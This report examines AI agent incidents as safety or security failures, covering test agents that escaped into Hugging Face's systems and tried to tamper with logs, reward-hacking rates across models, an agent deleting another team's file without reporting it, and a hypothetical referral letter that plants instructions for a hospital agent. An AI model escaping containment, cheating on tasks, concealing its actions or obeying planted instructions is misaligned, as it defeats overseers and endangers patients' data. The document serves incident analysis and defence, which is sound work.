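In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder (2026) reports that the agents acted on their own to get the solutions to a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached three outside organisations during tests. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described a British evaluation in which agents built on both companies' models also took unauthorised actions online.

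Hugging Face published its account on July 16, several days before OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to Fortune (2026). The two companies described the event differently. OpenAI's spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it "marks an important moment for AI safety". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called it the "first autonomous agent cyber attack", as quoted in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

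The incident can reasonably be called either a safety failure or a security failure. OpenAI's system did harm that nobody intended. Hugging Face had an intruder and, whatever the motive, had to find out what the intruder had reached and shut it out. Sorting by intent therefore gives the same event two labels, depending on whose system the assessor is responsible for.

#### The European Commission's response

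The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the office sent its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office reportedly found insufficient.

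The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A company can answer that question without knowing why an agent broke out.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Act may not apply, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

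### A referral letter with hidden orders

Suppose a hospital's agent reads referral letters, books appointments and sends emails. Someone sends in a letter containing an instruction, invisible to staff, to email the next day's patient list to an outside address. The agent emails the list from its own account, using only permissions the hospital gave it.

This is a security failure because it involves an attacker. But the attack works only because the model mistakes part of a letter for an instruction, and a letter written without malice could trigger the same flaw. If a family doctor writes "please cancel all further appointments" about one patient, the agent might cancel every appointment at the clinic.

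No leading model seems to be free of this weakness. In a contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to plant instructions for 13 models. No model "came out clean", according to Gray Swan's *Latest News* in March 2026. The contest doesn't show how often the weakness would matter in a hospital, where few people write letters to defeat the software.

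### How often agents cheat

Agents doing routine work also behave like the escaped agents on a small scale, and how often they do so depends heavily on the model. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published rates for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole to appear to have finished a task. The tests covered 20 models and 25 scenarios, and each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

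*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Nobody lost anything because it was a test, but the agent's behaviour resembles what Lemkin experienced.

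| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. A model's rate is hard to predict from its developer, because Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Small differences mean little because the estimates are uncertain. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may be hardly better than Gemini 4 Neon or almost as good as GPT-6.2 Sol. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers.

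An agent that rarely cheats can still be unsafe to leave unsupervised. A company that gave GPT-6.2 Astra 1,000 tasks like these a day should expect it to cheat on about eight. Some tests also miss cases of cheating, so AISI, which uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations, treats its results as lower bounds.

The ranking changes when an outsider supplies the text. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against prompt injection. Attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 17% per attempt would produce that figure. A hospital choosing a model for its referral letters needs both results, because a good score on one may be a poor predictor of the other.

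### Insider, faulty component or failed control

#### The agent as an insider

An insider threat is the risk that somebody with authorised access will do harm with it. CISA's definition includes harm the insider did not intend, so it can cover an AI agent. Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) comes close to this view when it raises the question of what happens once agents behave "less like a tool and more like an autonomous intrusion path".

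The practical advice is good. A company would give each agent its own account and as few permissions as possible, watch what it does, and require a second approval for anything destructive. The approval rule would probably have saved Lemkin's database, and it would also have limited the damage from the hospital's letter if the rule covered emails to outside addresses.

This view fits the escaped agents less well, because they were insiders at OpenAI but outsiders at Hugging Face, which had never given them any access to restrict. It can also mislead the hospital into focusing its inquiry on the agent as a disloyal insider, leaving the person who wrote the letter free to write another. Singhal points out that all copies of a model share its defects, so dismissing the agent wouldn't help if its replacement ran the same model.

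#### The agent as a faulty component

An engineer who finds a faulty valve reproduces the fault, repairs it, retests the valve and checks every other valve of that type. This is a sensible approach for Lemkin's database. It also has an advantage over the insider view because it leads the company to check all its agents that use the same model, not just the one that failed.

Unlike a faulty valve, an agent may look for another route after someone blocks the first. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Strict warnings and an explicit list of prohibited behaviour cut the share of attempts with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest wording, and four cheated more in response to warnings. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing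 the test's own infrastructure. Engineers who closed only the route the escaped agents had used could likewise see agents switch to another.

For the hospital, a component review would show that the model follows instructions written in letters. The reviewers might then close the case without investigating who sent the letter or where the patient list went.

#### The control that failed

A team can also ask which safeguard should have stopped the harm, regardless of the agent's nature. In Lemkin's case it was the separation between live and development data. For the escaped agents it was the developer's containment, and for the hospital it was a limit on where the agent could send patient data. A team can often identify the safeguard within a day, and it is something the team can repair.

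METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, grades incidents in a similar way. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' clear intentions. METR scores how far each agent overstepped and how far it concealed this, giving higher grades to conduct that only closer supervision could have detected or prevented. In 25 cases the agent did both to some degree. METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught all 44, a finding that does not depend on whether an agent can intend anything. The list is not a random sample, because METR chose 18 of the cases from its own tests for being interesting, and companies may not have reported or even noticed worse ones.

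Classifying an incident by the control that failed can mislead, because most incidents get past several safeguards and a team may be tempted to blame the one that is easiest to fix. The classification also does not explain why the agent behaved as it did, so it cannot show whether the agent would find another gap. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers who examined the Hugging Face incident say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, including how training and the conditions of use led to them.

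Relatedly, Singhal argues that an agent has "gone rogue" only if it has broken a limit that people set. An incident report should therefore also identify who made the decisions behind the incident, such as the decision to let Lemkin's agent write to the live database.

Classifying by failed control is the best starting point for all three cases, mainly because investigators can do it before they can explain the agent's behavior. The cause should go in a separate field of the incident report, which can be marked "unknown" until the cause is known and can list two causes. The hospital's report would eventually give the failed control as "no limit on outgoing patient data" and the causes as "planted instructions" and "a model that obeys them".

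### What to do before anyone knows the cause

1. **Contain the agent.** Stop it, cancel its logins and switch its work to people or simpler software. Pause other agents that use the same model or have read its output.
2. **Preserve evidence for both explanations.** Copy the records before restoring data or restarting anything.
3. **Repair the control that failed.** This can begin while the cause is still unknown.
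4. **Classify the cause later.** Name what evidence would change the team's mind, and who will look for it.

Containment has to include the other agents because bad conduct can spread between them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Agents were also given a new problem with an empty shared record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Deleting the bad example from a shared folder may therefore not be enough. Agents that have already read it should probably restart without any memory of it.

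The records should come from systems the agent could not change. None of METR's 44 cases involved an agent that effectively erased evidence, but METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to tamper with logs (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). An agent's own explanation is also weak evidence, as Lemkin discovered about the rollback.

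For the hospital, the useful records would include these:

| Evidence | Suggests an accident | Suggests an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the agent read beforehand | Ordinary letters and its user's instructions | Hidden instructions in a letter |
| Login and network records | The usual account and devices | A stolen login or an unknown device |
| Repeated runs on an isolated copy | It fails without the suspect letter too | It fails only with the suspect letter |
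| Where the data went | Nowhere, or to a plausible wrong address | To someone who could profit from it |

The hospital should repeat the runs, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. If the agent failed in 14 of 20 runs with the letter and 1 of 20 without it, the letter would probably be the trigger, though the one failure without it would also deserve attention. The table has limits. At Hugging Face, the network records would have suggested an attack, but no person had planned one.

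#### The cost of deciding too early

Suppose the hospital's agent cancels 40 appointments overnight. If staff assume a bug, they may restore the calendar, overwrite the agent's working files and restart it. But if a planted letter was the cause, the letter is still in the inbox and the agent may read it again. The overwritten files might also have shown whether any patient data left the hospital.

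Mistaking an accident for an attack can do as much harm as the reverse. If an agent misreads an ordinary letter, staff who suspect an attack might block the sender, reset every password and restart the agent, which could then misread the next letter in the same way. The blocked sender might be a family doctor whose patients need appointments.

A rough calculation can help the hospital decide how long to wait. Suppose staff have found and fixed a plausible bug. Three more days of investigation would cost $6,000 in overtime, and a second failure would cost $100,000. Assuming the extra days would reveal any planted letter, they are worth the money if the chance of one is above 6%. If 10% of such incidents are attacks, the hospital should keep the agent off for those three days.

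Now suppose staff search everything the agent read and find no hidden instructions. If such a search would detect an attack 70% of the time, the chance of one falls from 10% to about 3%:

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 0.03

The hospital can then reasonably restart the agent. But if someone overwrote half the files on the first morning, and the search would detect an attack only 30% of the time, the chance that there was an attack falls only to about 7%. That is still above 6%, so the agent should stay off for the extra three days.

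## Choosing controls when safety and security conflict

Keeping the hospital's agent off for three extra days lowers the risk of a second failure, but staff have to make every booking by hand in the meantime. Most controls have a similar drawback. The choice is harder when a control that makes attacks less likely also makes accidents more likely.

Security patches, which are software updates that close holes attackers could use, are an everyday example of this conflict. A bank that installs a patch without testing it may break its payment system, but testing it first gives attackers more time to get in.

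### The outages of November 2026

Between November 12 and 17, 2026, technical failures in the US disrupted email, flights, banking and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA). *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the bank and NSA outages to badly applied patches. AI models were finding software flaws much faster than before, and technical teams were racing to fix them before attackers with similar models could exploit them.

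If this explanation is right, the outages were safety failures that security work caused, and they could have happened without an attack on the banks or an AI malfunction. The evidence is stronger for some outages than for others.

| Date | What failed | Cause given so far | Link to patches for AI-found flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Microsoft's email and Teams | A bug introduced in July, extra traffic and reduced server capacity | None known |
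| November 13 | US air traffic | A contractor's work on a faulty network line | None known |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase's online banking and payments | A software bug, which an FBI official traced to that day's software release | Likely, but Chase has not confirmed it |
| November 17 | The NSA's classified network | Patching of PHP, a programming language | A patch was involved, but it is unclear whether AI found the flaw |
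| November 17 | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update | None known |

*The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the explanations from Microsoft, Chase and the FBI. Chase's "software bug" and the FBI's "software release" could each describe a faulty security patch or a faulty new feature. Customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and US Bank reported delays on transactions involving Chase, so some of the trouble at those banks may have started at Chase.

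Stronger evidence came from the banks. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites three people familiar with private talks, who said bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed fixes were to blame for the outages. A week later Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, publicly attributed the recent glitches to real-time AI cybersecurity patching (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Moynihan was in a position to know, but a bank would also rather blame diligent patching than old or neglected systems.

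The NSA at first mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance" (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and several other sources then traced the outage to the patching of PHP (CBS News, *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*). On November 18, it was still unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw (Matishak, 2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*). The network appeared to be working again by November 20 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*).

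Clayton told Congress that the outages were separate and that no state was behind them. Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, thought so many failures in a few days were too much of a coincidence, and wanted intelligence professionals to challenge the official view. Heavy patching could explain a cluster of outages without an attacker, because many organisations were changing their systems at the same time, but it would explain only the outages that patches caused.

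#### The air-traffic failure

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights across the country on November 13, delaying more than 10,000, according to *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026). Later testimony points to a different cause from that of the bank outages, though some commentators grouped the events together.

Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, explained the November ground stop to a House subcommittee on December 1, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). A technician from the contractor L3Harris tried and failed to install new communications equipment in Arkansas on October 21. On November 13 the technician tried again, unaware that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, and forced the change through. A flood of signals then spread over a backup copper line and shut down the network.

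L3Harris instead emphasises an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent upgrade from copper to fibre made worse. The two accounts differ over how much the technician was to blame, but neither involves AI or a security patch. The case is still useful to an assessor because the backup line helped to spread the failure, and a backup is much less valuable if a fault in the main system can reach it.

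### More patches than anyone can test

Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in its monthly update in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier. In November it fixed more than 1,200, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

Bank of America had put 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors to work on flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos and other advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of America Deploys 4,000 Workers to Patch Vulnerabilities* (2026). More work was probably coming, because Anthropic had identified 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software but had disclosed only 1,596, according to UK Finance, the trade body for British banks. Some of the rest may be false alarms.

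Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security told Reuters that emergency patches often reach core systems within hours, without the full set of tests. Because these patches also change parts of the system that everything else depends on, an error in one can do far more damage than an error in, say, the software for a branch's printers.

Regulators had anticipated the problem. In May 2026 the European Central Bank was pressing banks to fix flaws faster, while US regulators had set no formal expectations, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026). In July the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2026) warned that banks would need to patch urgently "without causing operational failures". UK Finance also expected faster patching to bring "change fatigue, testing constraints and outages".

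#### A failure of implementation or a necessary phase?

Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY AI, called the outages "a failure of implementation". An AI model can find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else the fix will break. The person who approves the patch sees a recommendation but not all the systems the patch affects. On this view, companies could have avoided much of the disruption by improving how they check and release patches.

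Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance considers outages from patching a necessary phase. There are too many patches for staff to test fully, and attackers can exploit the known flaws while staff delay installing them. Steinhauer expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. He compares the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse.

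Steinhauer is probably right that some disruption was unavoidable, since companies had to deal with years of hidden flaws in a short time. But they could have staggered the patches and prepared backups first, as a highway department staggers bridge closures and posts detours. Attackers are known to have exploited only about 1.4% of the flaws published in 2026, so most patches did not need to be installed within hours, and Shah's explanation fits those patches better. The surge will last longer than Steinhauer hopes if new software contains as many flaws as the old.

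### When should a bank wait?

Suppose, for illustration, that an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing a $10 million outage, and that a week of testing cuts the chance to 0.2%. If attackers exploit the flaw before the bank installs the patch, the breach costs $50 million.

Testing reduces the expected cost of an outage from $200,000 to $20,000, a saving of $180,000. The bank pays for this with seven more days of exposure. If d is the chance that attackers exploit the flaw at this bank on any given day, waiting pays when:

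7 × d × $50,000,000 < $180,000

This gives a d of about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The bank should test the patch for a week if the daily chance is lower than this, and install it at once if the chance is higher.

A constant daily chance of 0.05% adds up to about 17% over a year, so the threshold is higher than it sounds, and many flaws would fall below it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System can help sort them, but its score is the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw somewhere, not at a particular bank. Suppose a flaw has a score of 10% for the next 30 days, and there is a one in 20 chance that attackers who exploit it will also succeed at this bank. The bank's own risk is then 0.5% over 30 days, or about 0.017% a day. This is below the threshold, so the bank should test the patch.

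The estimate of d can change within the week. Once a patch is published, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. If someone releases a working attack on the third day, the bank should recalculate and will probably want to stop testing and install the patch. The $10 million also depends on who uses the system. A hospital would have to count patients harmed during an outage, and might reasonably test for longer than a bank would.

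#### A hundred patches

A 2% risk seems tolerable for one patch, but it accumulates. If the bank installs 100 such patches untested, and their faults are independent, the chance of at least one outage is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

With a week's testing for each patch, the chance would be about 18%. However, testing all of them leaves the most dangerous flaws open for a week. Suppose five of the 100 flaws have a 1% daily chance of exploitation, and the other 95 have a daily chance of 0.005%. The expected costs are roughly:

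| Policy | Outages | Breaches while waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install all 100 at once | $20.0 million | – | $20.0 million |
| Test all 100 for a week | $2.0 million | $18.6 million | $20.6 million |
| Install 5 at once, test 95 | $2.9 million | $1.7 million | $4.6 million |

The two uniform policies cost about the same, and sorting the patches first cuts the cost by more than three quarters. A security team that counts only breaches would choose the first policy, and an operations team that counts only outages would choose the second. The teams need to count losses from both breaches and outages in one calculation to see that sorting is cheaper.

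The result depends on correctly identifying the five dangerous flaws. If the bank misses one and tests it for a week with the others, the expected cost rises by about $3.2 million, but the mixed policy is still much cheaper than either uniform one. The table also assumes that the bank has enough staff to test 95 patches at once. If it can test only 19 a week, the last group waits five weeks, and the threshold for that group falls from 0.05% to about 0.01% a day.

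### Four other conflicts

#### Stopping or continuing when a check fails

Suppose each vibration reading from a generator carries a code computed with a secret key, and a reading arrives with the wrong code. An intruder may have changed the reading, or a technician may have let a key expire. Stopping the generator protects it if an intruder is hiding a fault, but it also cuts power to customers, and expired keys could be much more common than attacks.

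If expired keys cause 12 failed checks a year and each shutdown costs $50,000, a rule to shut down after every failed check costs $600,000 a year even without an attack. It also lets an intruder who knows the rule cut the power by corrupting one reading. A rule to keep running as normal after a failed check would let the same intruder hide a failing bearing.

The company can avoid both extremes by planning a reduced mode of operation. It could reject the suspect reading, ignore the AI's forecast and run the generator at lower power while a mechanic inspects it. A separate overspeed device would still stop the generator in an emergency. Engineers should decide beforehand how long the generator can safely run this way and who can extend that time. Otherwise the decision may fall to somebody under pressure to finish a job, like the technician who forced through the router change.

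#### Strict access or emergency access

A hospital's AI assistant may be set to summarise a patient's record only for that patient's own doctors. This rule protects privacy, but if the patient arrives unconscious in an emergency department, it could hide a drug allergy from the doctor treating them.

Hospitals often use "break-glass" access, which lets a clinician override a restriction on patient records by giving a reason. The system logs each override for later review. This accepts a greater risk of snooping in exchange for faster treatment, so it works only if the reviews are likely to catch misuse. Suppose staff use the override 2,000 times a month and reviewers check 100 uses at random. If five of the 2,000 were an employee looking up neighbours, the reviewers have only a 23% chance of seeing any of these lookups.

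Software could first clear the uses by clinicians who were on duty where the patient was being treated. If that leaves 80 unexplained uses, reviewers can check them all. They could still miss an employee who looked up a neighbour being treated in the employee's own department, so checking a small random sample of the cleared uses would also help.

The AI assistant should not be able to use the override by itself. Someone could plant a false claim of an emergency in a referral letter, just as the bank's customer claimed to have a supervisor's approval. A clinician should open the record under their own name, for one patient and a limited time, and the assistant's access should end when the clinician's does.

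#### Openness or concealment

Explaining how a loan model works helps honest applicants correct mistakes and outside experts find unfair refusals, but it also helps fraudsters write applications that will pass. With a keyed code, only the key has to stay secret, and a key is easier to replace than a bank's loan model.

Keeping a control secret often gives a bank less protection than it might expect. Suppose the model sends every loan above a secret limit, somewhere between $0 and $10,000, for a manual check. A fraudster who can tell which applications get the check can apply for $5,000, then $2,500 or $7,500, and keep halving the range. Ten applications are enough to find the limit to within $10. The bank would gain more from detecting linked applications, or from checking some smaller loans at random, than from secrecy alone.

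Concealment can also hide accidental failures. The original Epic sepsis model was proprietary, and hospitals learned how many cases it missed only when researchers compared its scores with patients' records. A sensible compromise is to disclose different amounts of detail to different audiences. The bank's validators need full access to the model. A refused applicant needs to know the specific reason, such as a mismatch between the stated income and a payslip, but not how large a mismatch triggers a refusal. The public can see error rates for different groups of applicants without learning how to deceive the model.

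#### Hardening or ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training can make a model harder to fool but slightly less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose a hospital can choose between two versions of its scan reader:

| | Tumours found in ordinary scans | Tumours found in scans an attacker has altered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 90% | 20% |
| Hardened version | 88% | 70% |

The hardened version misses two more tumours than the standard version in every 100 ordinary scans that show one, but finds 50 more in every 100 altered scans. It finds more tumours overall only if an attacker has altered more than about 3.8% of the scans that show one. Few hospitals would expect that many attacks, so the standard version misses fewer tumours on average. The hardened version does better against a determined attacker, who could choose to alter the scan of one particular patient.

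Before accepting this trade-off, the hospital should look for a control outside the model. Software could detect text in a scan and send the scan straight to a radiologist, which would leave the model's accuracy on other scans unchanged. Radiologists would get some extra work, because scans often carry harmless labels. An attacker might hide the text from the detector, so the hospital would need to test the detector against attackers who adapt to it.

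### Controls that reduce both risks

#### Limited permissions

In October 2026, four of the largest US banks were blocking customers' AI agents that tried to log in with the customer's password, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Outside agents can see accounts but cannot move money on their own.

Preventing a customer's AI agent from paying bills by itself protects the customer if the agent reads a $120 bill as $1,200 or obeys instructions hidden in a fake invoice. The bank does not have to work out which has happened. The customer loses some convenience, since the limit also applies to genuine bills. It does not protect confidentiality, because a hijacked agent that can read an account can still send the balance to a criminal.

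#### Staged release

In a staged release, the bank installs a patch on a few servers, watches them and then installs it on the rest. Suppose it starts with 5% of its servers and waits a day, which reveals four out of five faulty patches. A fault that it catches costs $500,000 instead of $10 million. The expected outage cost of an untested patch is then:

2% × (0.8 × $500,000 + 0.2 × $10,000,000) = $48,000

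At a daily risk of 0.05%, one more day of exposure adds $25,000, bringing the cost of staged release to $73,000, compared with $200,000 for installing the patch everywhere at once and $195,000 for a week of testing. Under these assumptions, staged release is the cheapest of the three when the daily risk is between about 0.01% and 0.3%. Above that range, the bank should install the patch everywhere immediately.

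Staged release also works for changes to AI models. A hospital could use a new version of its scan reader in one department first, and compare how many tumours the new and old versions miss and how well each resists planted text. But some faults appear only at full scale, like the backlog of requests from Waymo's cars, so the first stage should include a simulation of the heaviest expected load.

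#### A tested fallback

A fallback reduces the cost of a failure whatever the cause. If the bank can cut the cost of an outage from $10 million to $1 million by quickly restoring the previous version of its software, a week of testing saves only $18,000 per patch. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the daily chance of exploitation is below about 0.005%, a tenth of the earlier threshold. A bank that can quickly undo a faulty patch can therefore close security holes sooner.

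Returning to the old version also reopens the hole that the patch closed. While the bank repairs the patch, it needs a temporary defence, such as disconnecting the affected service from the internet. A hospital might fall back on paper drug charts, and a water company might fall back on manual operation, which many plants could not sustain for long.

Tests should cover the return to normal service as well as the switch to the fallback. Matishak reports that the NSA staggered employees' arrivals while its network was recovering, because logging in strained the system more than anything else. A bank could face the same problem when millions of customers try to check their balances after an outage. It can simulate this rush in tests and prepare to readmit customers in groups.

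## Who is responsible, what must be reported, and whether one process can cover both

In a hospital, the person who reports injuries from medical devices often works in a different department from the person who reports intrusions, and they report to different authorities. If an AI failure could be either an accident or an attack, both may send reports that nobody compares, or each may leave the reporting to the other.

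### How safety and security came to be separate

Qi and colleagues describe how governments negotiated nuclear safety and nuclear security separately. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety deals with accidents at power stations, while an older convention on physical protection covers theft and sabotage. The separation had a practical advantage, because the United States found it easier to share safety technology with other countries than to explain how a plant keeps intruders out, which can reveal its weak points. But the two communities developed their own laws and ways of sharing information, and in 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that both would benefit from working together more.

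Aviation has a similar division. Safety rules cover the aircraft and how crews operate it, while security rules cover passenger screening and cockpit doors. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, airlines reinforced those doors to keep hijackers out. The crew could still open the door with an emergency code if the pilot inside lost consciousness, but the pilot could override the code in case a hijacker had obtained it. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used this override to lock out the captain, then flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The door's design did not protect against an attacker who was already in the cockpit.

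US medical device manufacturers had a general duty to manage risk, but it did not mention attackers, and manufacturers overlooked them. That was why they needed the 2014 cybersecurity guidance mentioned in the first section. The much more specific law that followed in 2022 requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to plan how they will find and fix vulnerabilities, provide security updates and list the software components they use. If a hospital tells its AI team to "consider all risks", the team could easily overlook attackers too.

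Research funders also treat safety and security separately. Qi and colleagues note that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a separate programme on deception. A team studying why an AI that reads scans misses tumours, both by chance and through tampering, might have needed two grants.

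### Duties on organisations that use AI

The table covers deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. Developers, which make the systems, have separate duties. A hospital that builds its own AI system to read scans can be both.

The main EU laws are the network-security directive NIS2, which covers organizations including larger hospitals, power companies and water companies, and the financial resilience law DORA, which has applied to banks since January 2025. In the US, the main future rule comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule was still awaiting White House approval on November 10, more than a year after its legal deadline. Until it takes effect, critical infrastructure companies have no general duty to report incidents to CISA,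 although the grid-security standard CIP-008-6 already requires power companies to report some.

| Deployer and rule | What triggers a report | To whom | By when | Must it be an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital: FDA device reporting | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | The FDA and the manufacturer for a death, the manufacturer for an injury | 10 working days | No |
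| US hospital: health privacy law (HIPAA) | Improper disclosure of unsecured patient data | Patients and the US health department | 60 days, or yearly to the department for fewer than 500 patients | No |
| EU hospital or utility: NIS2 | An incident that severely disrupts services or does considerable damage, or could | The national cyber authority or response team | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | No |
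| US bank: regulators' notification rule | A computer incident that seriously disrupts the bank | Its main federal regulator | 36 hours | No |
| EU bank: DORA | A major technology incident | Its financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware | No, but an attack can lower the threshold |
| US listed company: SEC rule | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | The public | 4 business days after deciding that it matters | It must at least be "unauthorized" |
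| US power company: Form OE-417 | A large outage or certain cyber events | The Department of Energy | 1 hour for the most serious, 6 hours for some others | No |
| US power company: CIP-008-6 | Someone compromises critical grid systems, or tries to | The industry's information-sharing centre and CISA | 1 hour, or the next day for attempts | Yes, or a suspicious event |
| US critical infrastructure: CIRCIA (not yet in force) | A qualifying cyber incident or ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom | Depends on the final rule |

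Few of these rules limit reporting to attacks. NIS2 defines an incident by its effect on the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, so a bug that stops laboratory results from reaching doctors could qualify. US bank regulators gave a failed system upgrade as an example of a reportable incident, so a faulty security patch can count too.

The cause can still affect whether the organisation has to report. Under DORA, an incident that affects a critical service becomes "major" if an intruder gets in and could cause data losses. An accident has to meet two other thresholds, such as losses above €100,000 and more than two hours of downtime. A bank that assumes an intrusion was an accident could therefore wrongly decide that it has nothing to report. NIS2 also requires organisations to state in their first warning whether they suspect a malicious act.

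The bigger gap in reporting is for AI systems that run normally but give bad answers. The bank's loan model, for example, wrongly refused 300 good borrowers, but it is available, nobody has tampered with it and no data have leaked, so none of the bank's reporting duties in the table clearly applies. The rules distinguish computer failures from bad decisions more sharply than they distinguish accidents from attacks.

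#### Several reports about one incident

Banks and utilities complain more about overlapping rules than about gaps. In July 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that 80 federal cybersecurity regulations together contained at least 125 reporting requirements. The rule proposed under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) may duplicate one or more of 15 existing financial regulations.

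Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes a July 2026 GAO panel on overlapping incident-reporting rules, with two representatives each from energy, finance and healthcare. A credit union could have to report one incident to its regulator within 72 hours, to CISA within 24 to 72 hours under the proposed rule, and to investors within four business days, with a different definition each time. Six panelists are too few to represent three industries, but electricity, gas, oil and water groups had made similar complaints at CISA's public meetings in June.

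The same risk can also look larger or smaller depending on the reporting threshold. Ampyx Cyber notes that power companies filed only 16 reports in the first four years of CIP-008-6, and none described an incident serious enough to meet the standard's full definition. That count excludes every outage without a suspected attacker, so it isn't a full count of dangerous failures.

### Duties on developers

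Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. An incident is serious if an AI system, whether or not anyone attacked it, directly or indirectly causes a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

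The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) sets out the deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer normally has 15 days from becoming aware of the incident, but only ten for a death and two for a serious infrastructure disruption or an infringement that affects people across several countries. A developer that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

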